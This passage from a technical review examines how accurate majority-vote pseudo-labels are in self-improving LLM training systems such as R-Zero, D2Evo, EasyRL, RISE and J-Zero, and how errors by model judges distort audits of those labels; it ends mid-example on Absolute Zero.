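Between rounds, the proposer writes different problems, and the solver that votes on them receives more training. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline in label accuracy to harder problems, as does the VisPlay paper. Both papers scored several versions of the solver on every set of problems, so their explanation can be checked.

| Problems | Untrained solver | Solver after round 1 | Solver after round 2 | Solver after round 3 | Pseudo-labels |
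|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, round 1 | 48.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| R-Zero, round 2 | 52.5% | 53.0% | 51.5% | 53.5% | 69.0% |
| R-Zero, round 3 | 44.0% | 47.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% | 63.0% |
| VisPlay, round 1 | 39.0% | 44.0% | 45.5% | 49.0% | 72.0% |
| VisPlay, round 2 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 44.0% | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| VisPlay, round 3 | 36.0% | 40.0% | 41.5% | 45.0% | 61.0% |

Each column follows one solver, so any change down a column comes from the problems. Every column ends lower than it starts, which supports the view that the problems got harder. But the best-known example, R-Zero's fall from 59% to 47%, probably overstates the change, because that solver had just trained on problems from the first set and had an advantage there. The untrained solver, which had no such advantage, lost only 4 points.

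*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern in a related system whose solver can run code. The solver from the first round passed 64.0% of that round's problems, 58.5% of the second round's and 51.0% of the third's. Like the solver in the other system, it had trained on problems from the first round.

These scores depend on more than difficulty. R-Zero's solvers had to match GPT-4o's answers, so their scores would also fall if GPT-4o made more mistakes or if more of the problems had no definite answer. The ten-round audit found a growing share of invalid problems, so some of the apparent difficulty probably comes from badly written problems.

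Each row compares different solvers on the same problems. In VisPlay, the solver improves with every round of training. In R-Zero, the gains are smaller and less regular, but the third-round solver has the best score on every set. The drop in label accuracy was therefore not caused by the solver getting worse at answering questions.

Harder problems cannot be the whole explanation either, because the solver's improvement made up for most of the added difficulty. The solver from the previous round, which labelled the problems, scored 48%, 53% and 45% on R-Zero's three sets and 39%, 42.5% and 41.5% on VisPlay's. Between the first and last sets, these scores changed by 3 points or less, while label accuracy fell by 16 points for R-Zero and 11 for VisPlay.

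The benefit of voting shrank after the first round. In R-Zero's first round, the vote was right 31 percentage points more often than a single answer from the same solver. In the next two rounds, the advantage was 16 and 18 points. In VisPlay, it fell from 33 points to 22.5 and then 19.5. The agreement filter partly explains why the solver's own scores stayed level, since it only admits problems on which the solver is divided. But the same range of agreement let through a larger share of wrong labels as training went on.

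Training on majority answers may have made the solver repeat its mistakes more consistently, so that ten answers contained less independent information than before. Alternatively, the proposer may have learned to write problems with one especially tempting wrong answer. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to have early solvers vote on late problems and late solvers on early ones. The scores in the table cannot distinguish them because they come from the solvers' own answers, not from votes.

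DiagEvo's audit comes closest to isolating the solver's effect on label accuracy, because three differently trained solvers voted on the same problems. Their label accuracy in round five ranged from 65% to 75%. That 10-point difference must come from the solvers, so the way a solver trains can make its later labels better or worse. Even the best of the three was 8 points below the 83% that the plain version reached in round one. Harder problems may account for much of that gap, since DiagEvo found that a fixed solver made more errors on each system's later problems, with or without the memory.

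## Label accuracy in systems that use real problems, documents or a checking step

In R-Zero and DiagEvo, label accuracy fell while both the problems and the solver that labelled them were changing. Audits of two systems from 2026 each varied only one of these. In the D2Evo audit, a single solver labelled the problems from every round, while in the EasyRL audit each round's solver labelled the same real problems. Measured accuracy rose in both audits, although the new labels that EasyRL trained on became less accurate.

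### D2Evo: new problems modelled on real ones

*D2Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives its proposer real problems to imitate, taken from OpenRs-7K, a public set of mathematics problems with answers. The researchers had GPT-5.2 answer each problem and kept the 3,180 where its answer matched the official one. This should have removed most problems with faulty wording or a wrong answer key.

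One model plays both roles, and each round has four steps:

1. The solver attempts every real problem 32 times. The problems that it finds moderately difficult become examples.
2. The proposer reads an example and its worked solution, then writes a new problem of similar difficulty. It earns the full reward of 1 if 40% to 60% of the solver's ten answers agree. The reward falls quickly outside that range, to 0.56 if three answers agree and 0.25 if two do.
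3. The solver labels the new problems by majority vote. Only problems with a similarly split vote go forward, and GPT-5.2 double-checks their labels.
4. The solver trains on these problems together with the real examples, which keep their human answers.

As the model improves, real problems that used to be moderately difficult become easy, and harder ones replace them as examples.

For the audit, the researchers took 500 real problems and had each version of the proposer write four new problems based on each one. The solver from round three answered every new problem ten times, and the researchers compared its most common answer with GPT-5.2's. They measured a problem's difficulty as the share of the untrained model's 32 attempts that failed.

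| Proposer | 4B: labels matching GPT-5.2 | 4B: difficulty | 8B: labels matching GPT-5.2 | 8B: difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.7% | No figure | 36.1% | No figure |
| Round 1 | 64.5% | 58.1% | 65.7% | 45.7% |
| Round 2 | 70.8% | 70.7% | 72.1% | 64.4% |
| Round 3 | 76.5% | 73.9% | 75.3% | 70.7% |

Each figure is based on about 2,000 problems, so the sampling error is roughly 2 points either way. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain the rise, except perhaps in the 8B model's last step.

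A better solver cannot explain it either, because the same solver labelled every set. The problems must have changed. By round three, the proposer's problems were harder for the untrained model, but the trained solver and GPT-5.2 agreed on them more often. In R-Zero, harder problems had worse labels. D2Evo suggests this is avoidable, at least when the proposer starts from a sound problem.

### What the D2Evo audit leaves open

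The audit does not show how accurate the training labels were. In round one, those labels came from the untrained model, a weaker solver than the one in the audit. Training also used only problems with a split vote, where the most common answer is least reliable, while the audit does not seem to have been limited to such problems. Both differences suggest that the votes behind the training labels were less accurate than the table implies. GPT-5.2's check then made the labels more accurate by an unreported amount.

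The same model, GPT-5.2, screened the real problems, checked the training labels and judged the results. After three rounds of training on answers GPT-5.2 had approved, the solver may have learned to interpret ambiguous problems the way GPT-5.2 does, which would raise every figure in the table.

The solver had also trained most recently on problems from the round-three proposer. A similar advantage made R-Zero's problems seem to get harder faster than they did. This recent training could account for some of the 12-point rise between rounds one and three for the 4B model, but it is less likely to explain the 31-point jump between the untrained proposer and round one.

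Zhang and colleagues also ran R-Zero and found that its share of matching labels was lower than D2Evo's and soon levelled off. R-Zero's own audits showed a steep fall, so some of the contrast between the two systems probably comes from how researchers measured them. Real examples still seem to help, but it may be fairer to compare D2Evo's rising share with a flat one for R-Zero than with a falling one.

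Some of D2Evo's problems remained flawed. One published sample from round one describes an isosceles triangle with its vertex at (0, 10), a base from (5, 10) to (15, 10), and two equal sides of length 10. These three points lie on one line, so they don't form a triangle. The problem then asks for the height of a "third vertex", although it has already given all three. If a solver and a judge both ignore the first point, they can both get 10 + 5√3, and the label then counts as correct.

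A sample from round three is much harder but sound. It asks for the positive integer k that makes the roots of x³ − 12x² + kx − 1080 three distinct points on one line in the complex plane. The roots cannot all be real, because three positive numbers that add to 12 have a product of at most 64. One root must therefore be real and the other two a conjugate pair directly above and below it. All three have a real part of 4, which gives k = 302.

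Training the model to solve problems also seems to have made it better at writing them. After the 8B model's first round as a proposer, 65.7% of its labels matched. Training it as a solver raised this to 70.3%, without any more proposer training. When the researchers trained separate models for the two roles, mathematics benchmark scores fell by 1.4 points for the 4B model and 2.2 points for the 8B model.

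The opposite happened in R-Zero, where using one model for both roles made the labels much less accurate. D2Evo's model also learns from human answers and checked labels, which may stop a mistaken rule from shaping both the problems and their answers. The researchers did not measure label accuracy for the version with separate models, so this is a guess.

When the untrained 4B model wrote problems from real examples, fewer were usable as the examples became harder. "Usable" here again means that the vote matched GPT-5.2's answer, so the unusable problems include both broken ones and sound ones that the solver got wrong. D2Evo therefore starts with moderately difficult examples and moves to harder ones as the model improves. Choosing examples at random instead lowered the mathematics scores by 2.1 and 2.2 points. The researchers attribute this to invalid problems and unreliable labels, which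 fits their other evidence, but they report only benchmark scores for this comparison.

### EasyRL: real problems with hidden answers

EasyRL shows most clearly how label accuracy varies with difficulty, because it needs neither invented problems nor a judge. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 20,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, a public dataset with answers and difficulty ratings from 1 to 10. The solver first trains on 2,000 problems rated 3 to 4.5, with their correct answers. It then labels 18,000 problems rated 5 to 10 without seeing their answers. Comparing its labels with the hidden answers gives their accuracy, except where the dataset's own answers are wrong.

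In EasyRL, the solver attempts each problem twice. If the two answers agree, that answer becomes the label. If they differ, the solver receives both and either picks one or solves the problem again. EasyRL accepts the 30% of these disputed problems with the lowest measured uncertainty and leaves the others for the next round.

The table shows label accuracy for three small models, first on the whole pool and then on the problems that earlier rounds had not used. In round one the two sets of problems are the same.

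| Model and round | All 18,000 problems | Problems not yet used | Mean difficulty rating of newly selected problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, round 1 | 31.9% | 31.9% | 6.69 |
| Round 2 | 37.1% | 24.7% | 6.73 |
| Round 3 | 38.3% | 13.8% | 7.03 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, round 1 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 6.58 |
| Round 2 | 46.0% | 29.5% | 6.71 |
| Round 3 | 46.5% | 14.1% | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, round 1 | 17.7% | 17.7% | 6.80 |
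| Round 2 | 24.4% | 18.4% | 6.86 |
| Round 3 | 25.3% | 13.9% | 6.96 |

Accuracy on the whole pool rose in every round for all three models. The problems stayed the same, so the solver must have become better at labelling them. But the new training labels in each round came from the unused problems, and by round three only about one in seven of those labels was right. The rise in whole-pool accuracy in the first column therefore does not show that the training data improved.

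Agreement between attempts also grew faster than accuracy. The Llama model's two answers matched on 9.8% of the pool in round one and 31.7% in round three, while its label accuracy rose from 17.7% to 25.3%. Even if every correct label in round three came from a pair of matching answers, at least a fifth of the matching pairs were wrong.

For the smallest model, accuracy in round one dropped from 31.9% to 28.2% with a stricter agreement check that used four attempts instead of two. With four attempts, the model gave fully consistent answers to only 7.1% of the problems. Accuracy probably dropped because EasyRL still accepts 30% of the disputed problems, which made up about 60% of the accepted set with two attempts and about 80% with four.

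### Accuracy by difficulty band

Yu and colleagues also compared accuracy across the difficulty ratings. Accuracy fell steeply as problems became harder without the self-training rounds, but with them it was more even across the ratings and improved among problems rated 9 to 10. This improvement is surprising because a model's votes should be least reliable on the hardest problems. One possible explanation is that the ratings describe how hard a problem is to solve, and some difficult problems have answers that are easy to guess.

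The problems' published difficulty ratings explain little of the fall in accuracy between rounds. For the smallest model, the mean rating of the selected problems rose by only 0.04 between rounds one and two, but accuracy fell by 7 points. For the 7B model, the mean rating rose by 0.13 and accuracy fell by almost 12 points. The unused problems were those on which the solver had given conflicting answers, so disagreement among its answers seems to predict a wrong label better than a published difficulty rating does.

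That matters for systems like R-Zero, which target problems with split votes. EasyRL instead trains on the most consistent answers first and the disputed problems later, but its labels still became less accurate once training reached the disputed problems.

The smallest model's average on five mathematics tests still rose, from 35.7 after training on the labelled problems alone to 37.1, 38.6 and 40.3 after three rounds of self-training. A fourth round raised it to 40.4 and a fifth lowered it to 39.5. Every round also included the 2,000 problems with correct answers, which may have limited the harm from the wrong labels.

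### Human examples in R-Few

R-Few adds human-labelled problems to R-Zero's method without changing how the new problems get their labels (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*). The human-labelled problems are 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600) of the 232,000 questions and answers in WebInstruct, a collection from the web. The proposer is given zero to five of these examples, chosen at random, each time it writes a problem. The solver trains on a mixture of new and human-labelled problems, again limited to those of medium difficulty.

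The solver still labels the new problems by majority vote, so a shared mistake gets through as it does in R-Zero. Nothing checks that a new problem is well-posed either. The examples can only make a sound problem more likely. (The paper also describes a reward for staying close to the human examples, but its formula for the proposer's reward leaves this out.)

R-Few's examples did keep the proposer from drifting. In the researchers' run of R-Zero, a measure of variety in wording fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. It then recovered, but only because the questions had become extremely long. With R-Few, both length and variety stayed stable.

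Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer questions from different stages of training to measure how hard the questions were. They could have used the same answers to check the pseudo-labels, but they report only difficulty and benchmark scores. Across nine tests, the 8B model averaged 53.7 with R-Zero, 55.1 with 1% of the human data and 56.7 with 5%. Part of that gain presumably comes from training directly on human answers, so it is not evidence that the labels on the new problems improved.

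### Source documents in SPICE and DARC

SPICE takes its reference answers from documents, so unlike a majority vote, it can correct a mistake that all the solver's attempts share.

Using documents introduces other errors. The proposer can extract the wrong phrase, or write a question that makes sense only to a reader who has the document, such as one about "the second experiment". The document itself may also be wrong.

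SPICE's reward gives some protection against wrong answers. According to Yu and colleagues' summary, the proposer's reward is highest when the variance of the solver's results is 0.25, which happens when half the attempts match the answer extracted from the document. If that answer is wrong and no attempt matches it, the variance is zero, so the proposer receives only about 0.04 out of 1 and the solver learns nothing.

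As in R-Zero, an ambiguous question can still earn the full reward. Suppose a document about a war gives the number of soldiers killed, and the proposer asks how many people died. If half the solver's attempts include civilians, the question earns that reward, and the solver learns to leave civilians out.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) lists DARC and SPICE among the systems that draw new tasks from outside text. In DARC, a teacher that can see the document produces the answers for a solver that cannot. The teacher works on the finished question, so it may detect that the document does not contain an answer. But a teacher with the same tendencies as the solver could still misread the document in the same way each time, and access to the document does not make an ambiguous question clear.

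The comparisons with SPICE in the D2Evo and R-Few papers use benchmark scores, not label accuracy. On seven mathematics tests with the 4B model, D2Evo averaged 51.4 and SPICE 50.6. On the nine tests in the R-Few paper, SPICE averaged 51.4 and R-Few 50.7 with the 4B model, while SPICE averaged 55.4 and R-Few 56.7 with the 8B model. These differences are small and reflect the amount and kind of training data as well as the quality of the answers.

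### A supervisor with the solver's weights in RISE

Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, have the solver check the training data itself. Their system trains models that read images. The proposer looks at a picture and writes a question, and the solver answers it ten times. A copy of the current solver then acts as a supervisor and makes two yes-or-no decisions:

- whether the question is clear and can be answered from the picture alone
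- whether the majority answer is correct.

RISE keeps a question only if it passes both checks and between 30% and 80% of the answers agree. The first check also counts towards the proposer's reward, so training pushes the proposer towards valid questions.

The share of questions that were valid and had a correct label stayed high with the supervisor, but without it fell below 10% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and to around 30% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Many of the bad questions asked for an estimate, such as a quantity or a physical measurement that no one could determine from the picture. The solver's guesses varied, which made these questions look suitably difficult.

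One reason a model can catch errors in its own majority answers is that judging a finished question and answer is a different task from producing them, and often an easier one. Another is that the check also covers invalid questions, which a model may recognise more easily than wrong answers. For example, it may easily see that a photograph does not show how much a car weighs but fail to notice that it has miscounted the people in the photograph.

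The researchers tested the supervisor during Qwen3-VL's training by comparing its decisions with those of Qwen3.5-Plus, a stronger model. By that comparison, the supervisor caught about 90% of the bad items, and about 70% of the items it rejected were bad. The researchers do not give separate results for invalid questions and wrong answers, so the rate for wrong answers to valid questions could be much lower than 90%.

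How clean the remaining data is also depends on how much of the original data was bad. Suppose the supervisor checks 1,000 items at those rates:

| Bad items before the check | Items rejected | Items kept | Bad items among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 386 | 614 | 30 (5%) |
| 500 | 643 | 357 | 50 (14%) |
| 700 | 900 | 100 | 70 (70%) |

In the last row the check achieves nothing, because the kept items are as bad as the original ones. Rejecting 90% of items at random would work equally well. The same two rates are therefore consistent with a useful filter or a useless one. RISE is probably nearer the first two rows, since its proposer also learns to write valid questions and the measured quality of its data stayed high.

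The benchmark results support this. When the two roles alternated every five updates without the supervisor, Qwen2.5-VL's average fell from 50.4 after 20 updates to 44.9 after 60, below its starting average of 48.2. With the supervisor, it rose from 50.6 to 51.7. The stronger Qwen3-VL did not collapse without the supervisor, but it finished 1.2 points lower than it did with the full system.

### A trained judge in J-Zero

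J-Zero has no reference answers. Instead, a separate judge model scores each answer. The solver's reward increases with the score, while the proposer's reward increases when the solver scores badly. The system can therefore train on requests that have no single right answer, such as writing a resignation email. Its prompt asks that at most about one request in six involve mathematics or logic.

The judge can reward a wrong answer if it is well written, and a proposer looking for low scores may find requests that no one could answer well. A fixed judge is also limited by what it can already recognise, so J-Zero trains it further in every round. This requires pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and J-Zero obtains them from two assumptions:

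- The solver answers better than the proposer, because only the solver has trained to answer.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is better than one the solver writes in a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues measured how often these assumptions, which take the place of labels, were right. They had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair, in both orders, and left out ties. In the first round, Claude preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's in 87.9% of pairs, but it preferred the assembled answer in only 21.1%. The preference for the solver's answer later fell to about 66%, as the requests became difficult for both models. The preference for the assembled answer passed 50% in the fourth round and reached 70% to 80% once the solver could handle the subtasks reliably.

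The judge trains on equal numbers of both kinds of pair, so only about 54.5% of its training labels agreed with Claude in the first round, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to around 70% by the later rounds. This is another case of rising label accuracy, although the labels indicate which of two answers is better, not whether either is correct.

The poor start did no visible damage. On RM-Bench, a separate test in which judges choose between a better and a worse answer, the judge's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over ten rounds. The largest gain, from 85.1% to 89.9%, was on pairs where the worse answer is more polished. This is encouraging because a judge that favored polish over correctness would train the solver to write polished but wrong answers.

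Much of J-Zero's success also came from the judge it started with, an off-the-shelf model trained on preference data that people had helped to curate. Human judgement therefore entered the system even though its tasks did not come from people. With the 4B model, J-Zero averaged 54.4 on tests with checkable answers, compared with 49.6 for R-Zero. A version that never updated the judge reached 52.7, so about two thirds of the advantage over R-Zero remained without further training of the judge.

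## How far the outside judges can be trusted

The label accuracies for R-Zero, VisPlay and D2Evo all depend on a stronger model's answers. When that model is wrong, the audit can count a right label as wrong or a wrong label as right. How much this matters depends on how often the stronger model errs and whether it errs on the same problems as the solver.

### An audit step by step

An audit of pseudo-labels usually has four steps:

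1. Researchers draw a sample of problems from a round of training.
2. The judge solves each problem.
3. A program or a model decides whether the judge's answer is equivalent to the pseudo-label.
4. The researchers count the matches and report their share as the label accuracy.

The sample can mislead if it differs from the problems the solver trained on, for example because the researchers drew it before the agreement filter. The judge's answers are a bigger risk, because nothing later in the audit corrects them. Huang and colleagues state that they assumed GPT-4o to be a perfect annotator. In the DiagEvo audit, people corrected Qwen3.8-Max's 16-sample votes, but *Learning What to Practice* does not report how many answers they changed. That number would have measured the judge's error rate directly.

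The people probably matter more than the 16 votes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed votes of 50 samples each on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, it reached that level of agreement on a wrong answer for every person who ran the test. Qwen3.8-Max should make such errors less often, because it is much newer and a multiple-choice test makes repeated errors more likely, but a judge's votes, like a solver's, can still agree and be wrong.

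**Comparing answers.** This step is easy when answers are whole numbers. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5's verdicts agreed with exact matching rules on 99.31% of 70,431 such answers. The rules could not extract an answer from another 26% of the attempts, which may have been harder to grade.

Formulas are harder to compare. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, graded answers to 4,181 Olympiad-level problems with GPT-5 mini and with Omni-Judge, a model trained for this task. On one problem, the reference answer was a sum and GPT-5 gave the equivalent closed form, ⌈n(n+1)/3⌉. Omni-Judge rejected it because the two expressions looked different. It also rejected a fraction that differed from the reference only in how far it was simplified.

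The two graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. Fourteen had faulty problems or reference answers, and Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest. That implies it misgraded about 7% of all of GPT-5's answers, not counting any that both graders got wrong.

The grading prompt matters too. For R-Zero's benchmark tests, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the two answers without the problem and asked for a yes or no. The answers alone don't establish whether "2, 3" and "3, 2" are equivalent. They are if the problem asks for the roots of an equation, but not if it asks for a point's coordinates.

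**Problems with no right answer.** If a problem is not well-posed, a good judge should decline to answer it. The refusal matches no pseudo-label, so the audit correctly counts the label as wrong. Ballon and colleagues gave GPT-5 61 problems that had lost their images. It responded to 28 with a request for the missing information. For the rest, it either did not need the image or made assumptions. If the solver makes the same assumption as the judge, the audit wrongly counts the solver's label as right.

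### How a judge's mistakes change the result

Let a be the true label accuracy, j the judge's accuracy, and c the chance that the judge and the label give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The two answers match if both are right, or if both are wrong in the same way. The measured accuracy m is therefore

m = a·j + (1 − a)(1 − j)·c

Suppose 70% of the labels are right, the judge is right 90% of the time whether or not the label is right, and c, the chance that the two give the same answer when both are wrong, is 0.2. Both are right on 63% of the problems, and they share a wrong answer on another 0.6%. The audit's estimate of label accuracy is therefore 63.6%, which is 6.4 points too low.

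This formula assumes independence: the judge is no more likely to fail on problems that the solver got wrong than on the rest. That is unrealistic, since a hard or badly worded problem can defeat both. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that drops the assumption. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, the share of problems that both get wrong is

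B = (1 − a)(1 − j) + ρ√(a(1 − a)·j(1 − j))

The measured accuracy then becomes

m = a + j − 1 + (1 + c)·B

Researchers have estimated both ρ and c for other tasks. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.25 when pairs of models judged whether claims were true. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured c on two large collections of multiple-choice answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other. Random choice would have given 13% and 33%.

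With a true label accuracy of 70% and a judge accuracy of 90%, these values give:

| Correlation of errors, ρ | Chance of the same wrong answer, c | Measured label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 63.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 67.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 69.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 70.3% |

In the last two rows, the judge rejects about as many right labels as it approves wrong ones, so its errors nearly cancel. An imperfect judge therefore does not always make labels look worse than they are. This balance is partly luck, though, and open-ended mathematics may have a lower c because it allows many more wrong answers.

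If answers are compared correctly, the labels' measured accuracy differs from their true accuracy by at most the judge's error rate, whether or not the judge and the labels share errors. This is because the judge's verdict on a label is right whenever its own answer is right. With a 90% accurate judge, labels that are 70% accurate could have a measured accuracy anywhere from 60% to 80%.

This limit holds only if any definite answer the judge gives to an ill-posed problem counts as an error. Suppose a fifth of the problems have no right answer, and the judge happens to match the label on half of those. On the other four fifths, the judge makes no mistakes and 80% of the labels are right. Only 64% of all the problems then have a right label, but the audit reports 74%.

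Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it approved wrong answers it shared with them. It underrated stronger models, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. The overrating was worst for models from the judge's own company or family.

Choosing a judge from another model family may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues also used two kinds of classifier to read models' verdicts from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one classifier and from 0.42 to 0.35 with the other. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first classifier but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. The models' individual accuracy also mattered, and it varied widely between pairs.

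Requiring two judges to agree does not fully solve the problem either. For the worst pairs, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written answers were false.

### R-Zero's two judges

These formulas help interpret the gap between R-Zero's two audits. In the third round, GPT-4o's answers matched 63.0% of the labels and Gemini's matched 48.8%. Suppose the labels in both samples were equally accurate, which is uncertain because the audits may have covered different training runs.

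If the judges' errors were independent of the solver's and never matched its wrong answers, m would equal a·j, and Gemini's accuracy would be 48.8/63.0, or about 77%, of GPT-4o's. Gemini would then have been wrong on about 23% of the problems even if GPT-4o had made no errors.

Shared errors are another possible explanation. If Gemini made no mistakes, only 48.8% of the labels were right. GPT-4o could still have matched 63.0% of all the labels by repeating the solver's wrong answer on at least 28% of the wrongly labelled problems. Given how often Kim and colleagues found that two models agree when both are wrong, GPT-4o would have to be wrong on roughly half to two thirds of those problems. That error rate is high, but the solver's vote also failed on these problems, and many of them may have had no right answer.

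The truth may well lie between these two cases. If the labels were equally accurate, the two judges' error rates add up to at least 14 points. Sampling error makes that minimum uncertain, since the interval for the gap runs from 6 to 22 points. The paper does not name the version of Gemini, which makes it harder to guess which judge was better.

### When the judge gets worse on harder problems

A constant error rate shifts every round by a similar amount, so the trend survives. But proposers tend to write harder problems as training goes on, and the judge may make more mistakes on them. In this made-up example, label accuracy never changes (c is 0.2, and errors are independent):

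| Round | True label accuracy | Judge's accuracy | Measured label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 76.2% |
| 2 | 80% | 85% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 80% | 75% | 61.0% |

The audit would report a drop of 15 points, almost the same as the 16 points that GPT-4o found for R-Zero.

*From Calculation to Adjudication* found that model judges do well on easy mathematics problems and badly on difficult ones. Even comparing answers gets harder on difficult problems. When Ballon and colleagues graded Gemini 3 Pro's answers, Omni-Judge gave it a score 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12.0 points lower on the hardest. A poor answer checker alone could therefore make a model's score drop by almost 9 points between the easiest and hardest problems.

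But for R-Zero, a weakening judge probably explains only part of the decline. The untrained solver's score against GPT-4o's answers fell from 48% on the first set of problems to 44% on the third. If GPT-4o had lost a fifth of its accuracy, as in the example, that score should have dropped to about 38%, even if the problems were no harder for the solver. The smaller drop suggests that GPT-4o lost at most about 8% of its accuracy, which would lower a label accuracy of 79% to about 72%, not 63%. This is a rough estimate from samples of 200, and it assumes that GPT-4o shared few errors with the solver.

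Measured accuracy can also stay level while the labels get worse, if later problems increasingly lead the solver and the judge to the same wrong answer. This is a particular concern for D2Evo, whose solver trained on labels that its judge had approved.

In the DiagEvo study, label accuracy fell from 83% to 65% under the plain method, which lacks DiagEvo's additions. Judge error is less likely to explain that fall, because people checked the answers in every round. The study's comparison of three solvers in round five is even more reliable, because a faulty reference answer could distort it only by favouring one solver. *Learning What to Practice* warns against comparing its difficulty scores with R-Few's, because different judges supplied the answers. The same caution applies to comparing label accuracies from different papers.

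### Measured error rates of model judges

The best evidence on judges comes from studies in which people checked the judges' work. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from a group of simple benchmarks and checked every remaining error by hand. Almost every leading model of the time still made mistakes on almost every benchmark, except for a few sets of very simple arithmetic problems.

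Judging a solution is harder without a reference answer. *LiveBench* (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo mark answers to competition mathematics and logic puzzles without giving it the correct answers, and found error rates far too high for practical use. Current models are much better at mathematics, so these rates are out of date. But a judge without a reference answer is still error-prone whenever the proposer's problems approach the limit of what the judge can solve.

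Checking only the final answer is more reliable than assessing a whole solution. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) compared both approaches with human verdicts on 80 examples. A judge that assessed each solution as a whole agreed poorly with people, while one that checked only the final answer agreed almost perfectly.

Newer models still have trouble with full solutions. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, had four models grade 224 high-school students' exam answers and 224 solutions that models had written to the same 14 problems. The judges saw the reference solution and the marking scheme. The table shows how often a judge's mark was at least two points away from an expert's:

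| Judge | Solutions by models | Solutions by students |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

A second person marked 50 of the students' answers, and their marks never differed from the first person's by that much. When Gemini's marks were far off, it had often given partial credit that the student had not earned or missed a gap in the argument.

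The column for solutions by models is the relevant one for self-improvement. GPT-5.2 was also the judge in D2Evo, but its error rate of 26.9% does not apply there, because D2Evo required it to produce final answers. These error rates matter more for systems like J-Zero, in which a model scores whole answers.

**Recognising bad problems.** Model judges seem much worse at spotting faulty problems than at checking answers. *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work* (Geisler and Kortemeyer, 2026) studied 543 physics problems that a chatbot wrote for students preparing for an exam. Kortemeyer, who had taught introductory physics for over two decades, solved and rated every problem. Three inexpensive models then judged the same problems.

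OpenAI's o3-mini correctly judged whether the chatbot's answer was right in 86.2% of cases. It was 90.6% accurate at judging whether a problem could be solved, but this figure is misleading because most of the problems were solvable. The published scores, which average the results for solvable and unsolvable problems, imply that o3-mini caught only about a fifth of the unsolvable ones. GPT-4o was the best of the three judges at telling whether a problem was specific and complete, but its scores imply that it also caught only about a fifth of the faulty ones.

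Both models are old, and newer ones may do much better. But GPT-4o was the judge in R-Zero's main audit, so using it to screen out invalid problems first might not have helped much. The validity verdicts in *Questioning the Questions* come from a much newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol, but they can also be wrong.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Researchers can correct an audit without having people check every label. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. People check a small calibration sample, which gives two rates: t, the share of right labels that the judge approves, and f, the share of wrong labels that it approves. The corrected label accuracy is

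a = (m − f) / (t − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this from a relation like the formula for m above, where t is j and f is (1 − j)·c. In the first example, t is 0.9 and f is 0.02, so a measured 63.6% becomes 70%.

Suppose the judge approves 63% of the labels in an audit, and a calibration sample shows that it approves 90% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones. The corrected share of right labels is (0.63 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or about 61%. If the judge instead approves 70% of right labels and 50% of wrong ones, the corrected share is 65%, but it is much less certain because each point of error in the original 63% moves it by five points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in this way when the judge is weak.

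Small calibration samples add uncertainty. If people check 100 labels and find 20 wrong, and the judge approved 4 of those 20, the estimate of f is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 42%.

Reusing a calibration sample also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. They may well change during self-improvement, since the problems and the solver's mistakes change from round to round. To correct a trend like R-Zero's, people would have to check some labels from every round.

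## Answers computed by running a program

Some systems prevent most wrong reference answers by having a program compute them. The program's output does not depend on the solver's votes, so a mistake shared by all the solver's attempts cannot become the reference answer. A stronger judge can estimate how many reference answers are wrong, but only after the solver has produced them.

### The three task types in Absolute Zero

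In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions about short Python programs that the model wrote itself. The same model proposes and solves the questions, starting from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

Suppose the proposer writes this program, which counts the three-digit numbers whose digits add up to s:

```python
def f(s):
    return sum(1 for n in range(100, 1000)
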